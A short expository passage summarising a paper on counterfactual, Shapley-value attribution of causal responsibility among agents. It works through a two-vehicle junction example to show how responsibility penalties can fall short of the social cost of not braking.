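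*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which two vehicles approach a snowy junction. If they brake, the first stops with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.4. If neither brakes, they are certain to crash, and the Shapley value gives the first a degree of responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop. If both brake, each has a degree of 0, although they still crash with a probability of 0.12. The degrees always add up to the probability of a crash minus this unavoidable 0.12.

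Zero responsibility for everyone therefore makes a crash as unlikely as the vehicles can make it, but ignores the time they lose by stopping. The paper's agents weigh the risk of a crash against the lost time, and how well they do so depends on the penalty for responsibility. Suppose a crash costs society 100 units, and each vehicle's penalty is 100 times its degree of responsibility. If the first vehicle is not braking, the second raises the probability of a crash from 0.6 to 1 by not braking either. This adds 40 units to the expected cost of a crash, but the second vehicle's penalty is only 24. If braking would cost it 30 units, it won't brake, although braking would save 10 units overall. It would brake if its penalty were the full 40 units.
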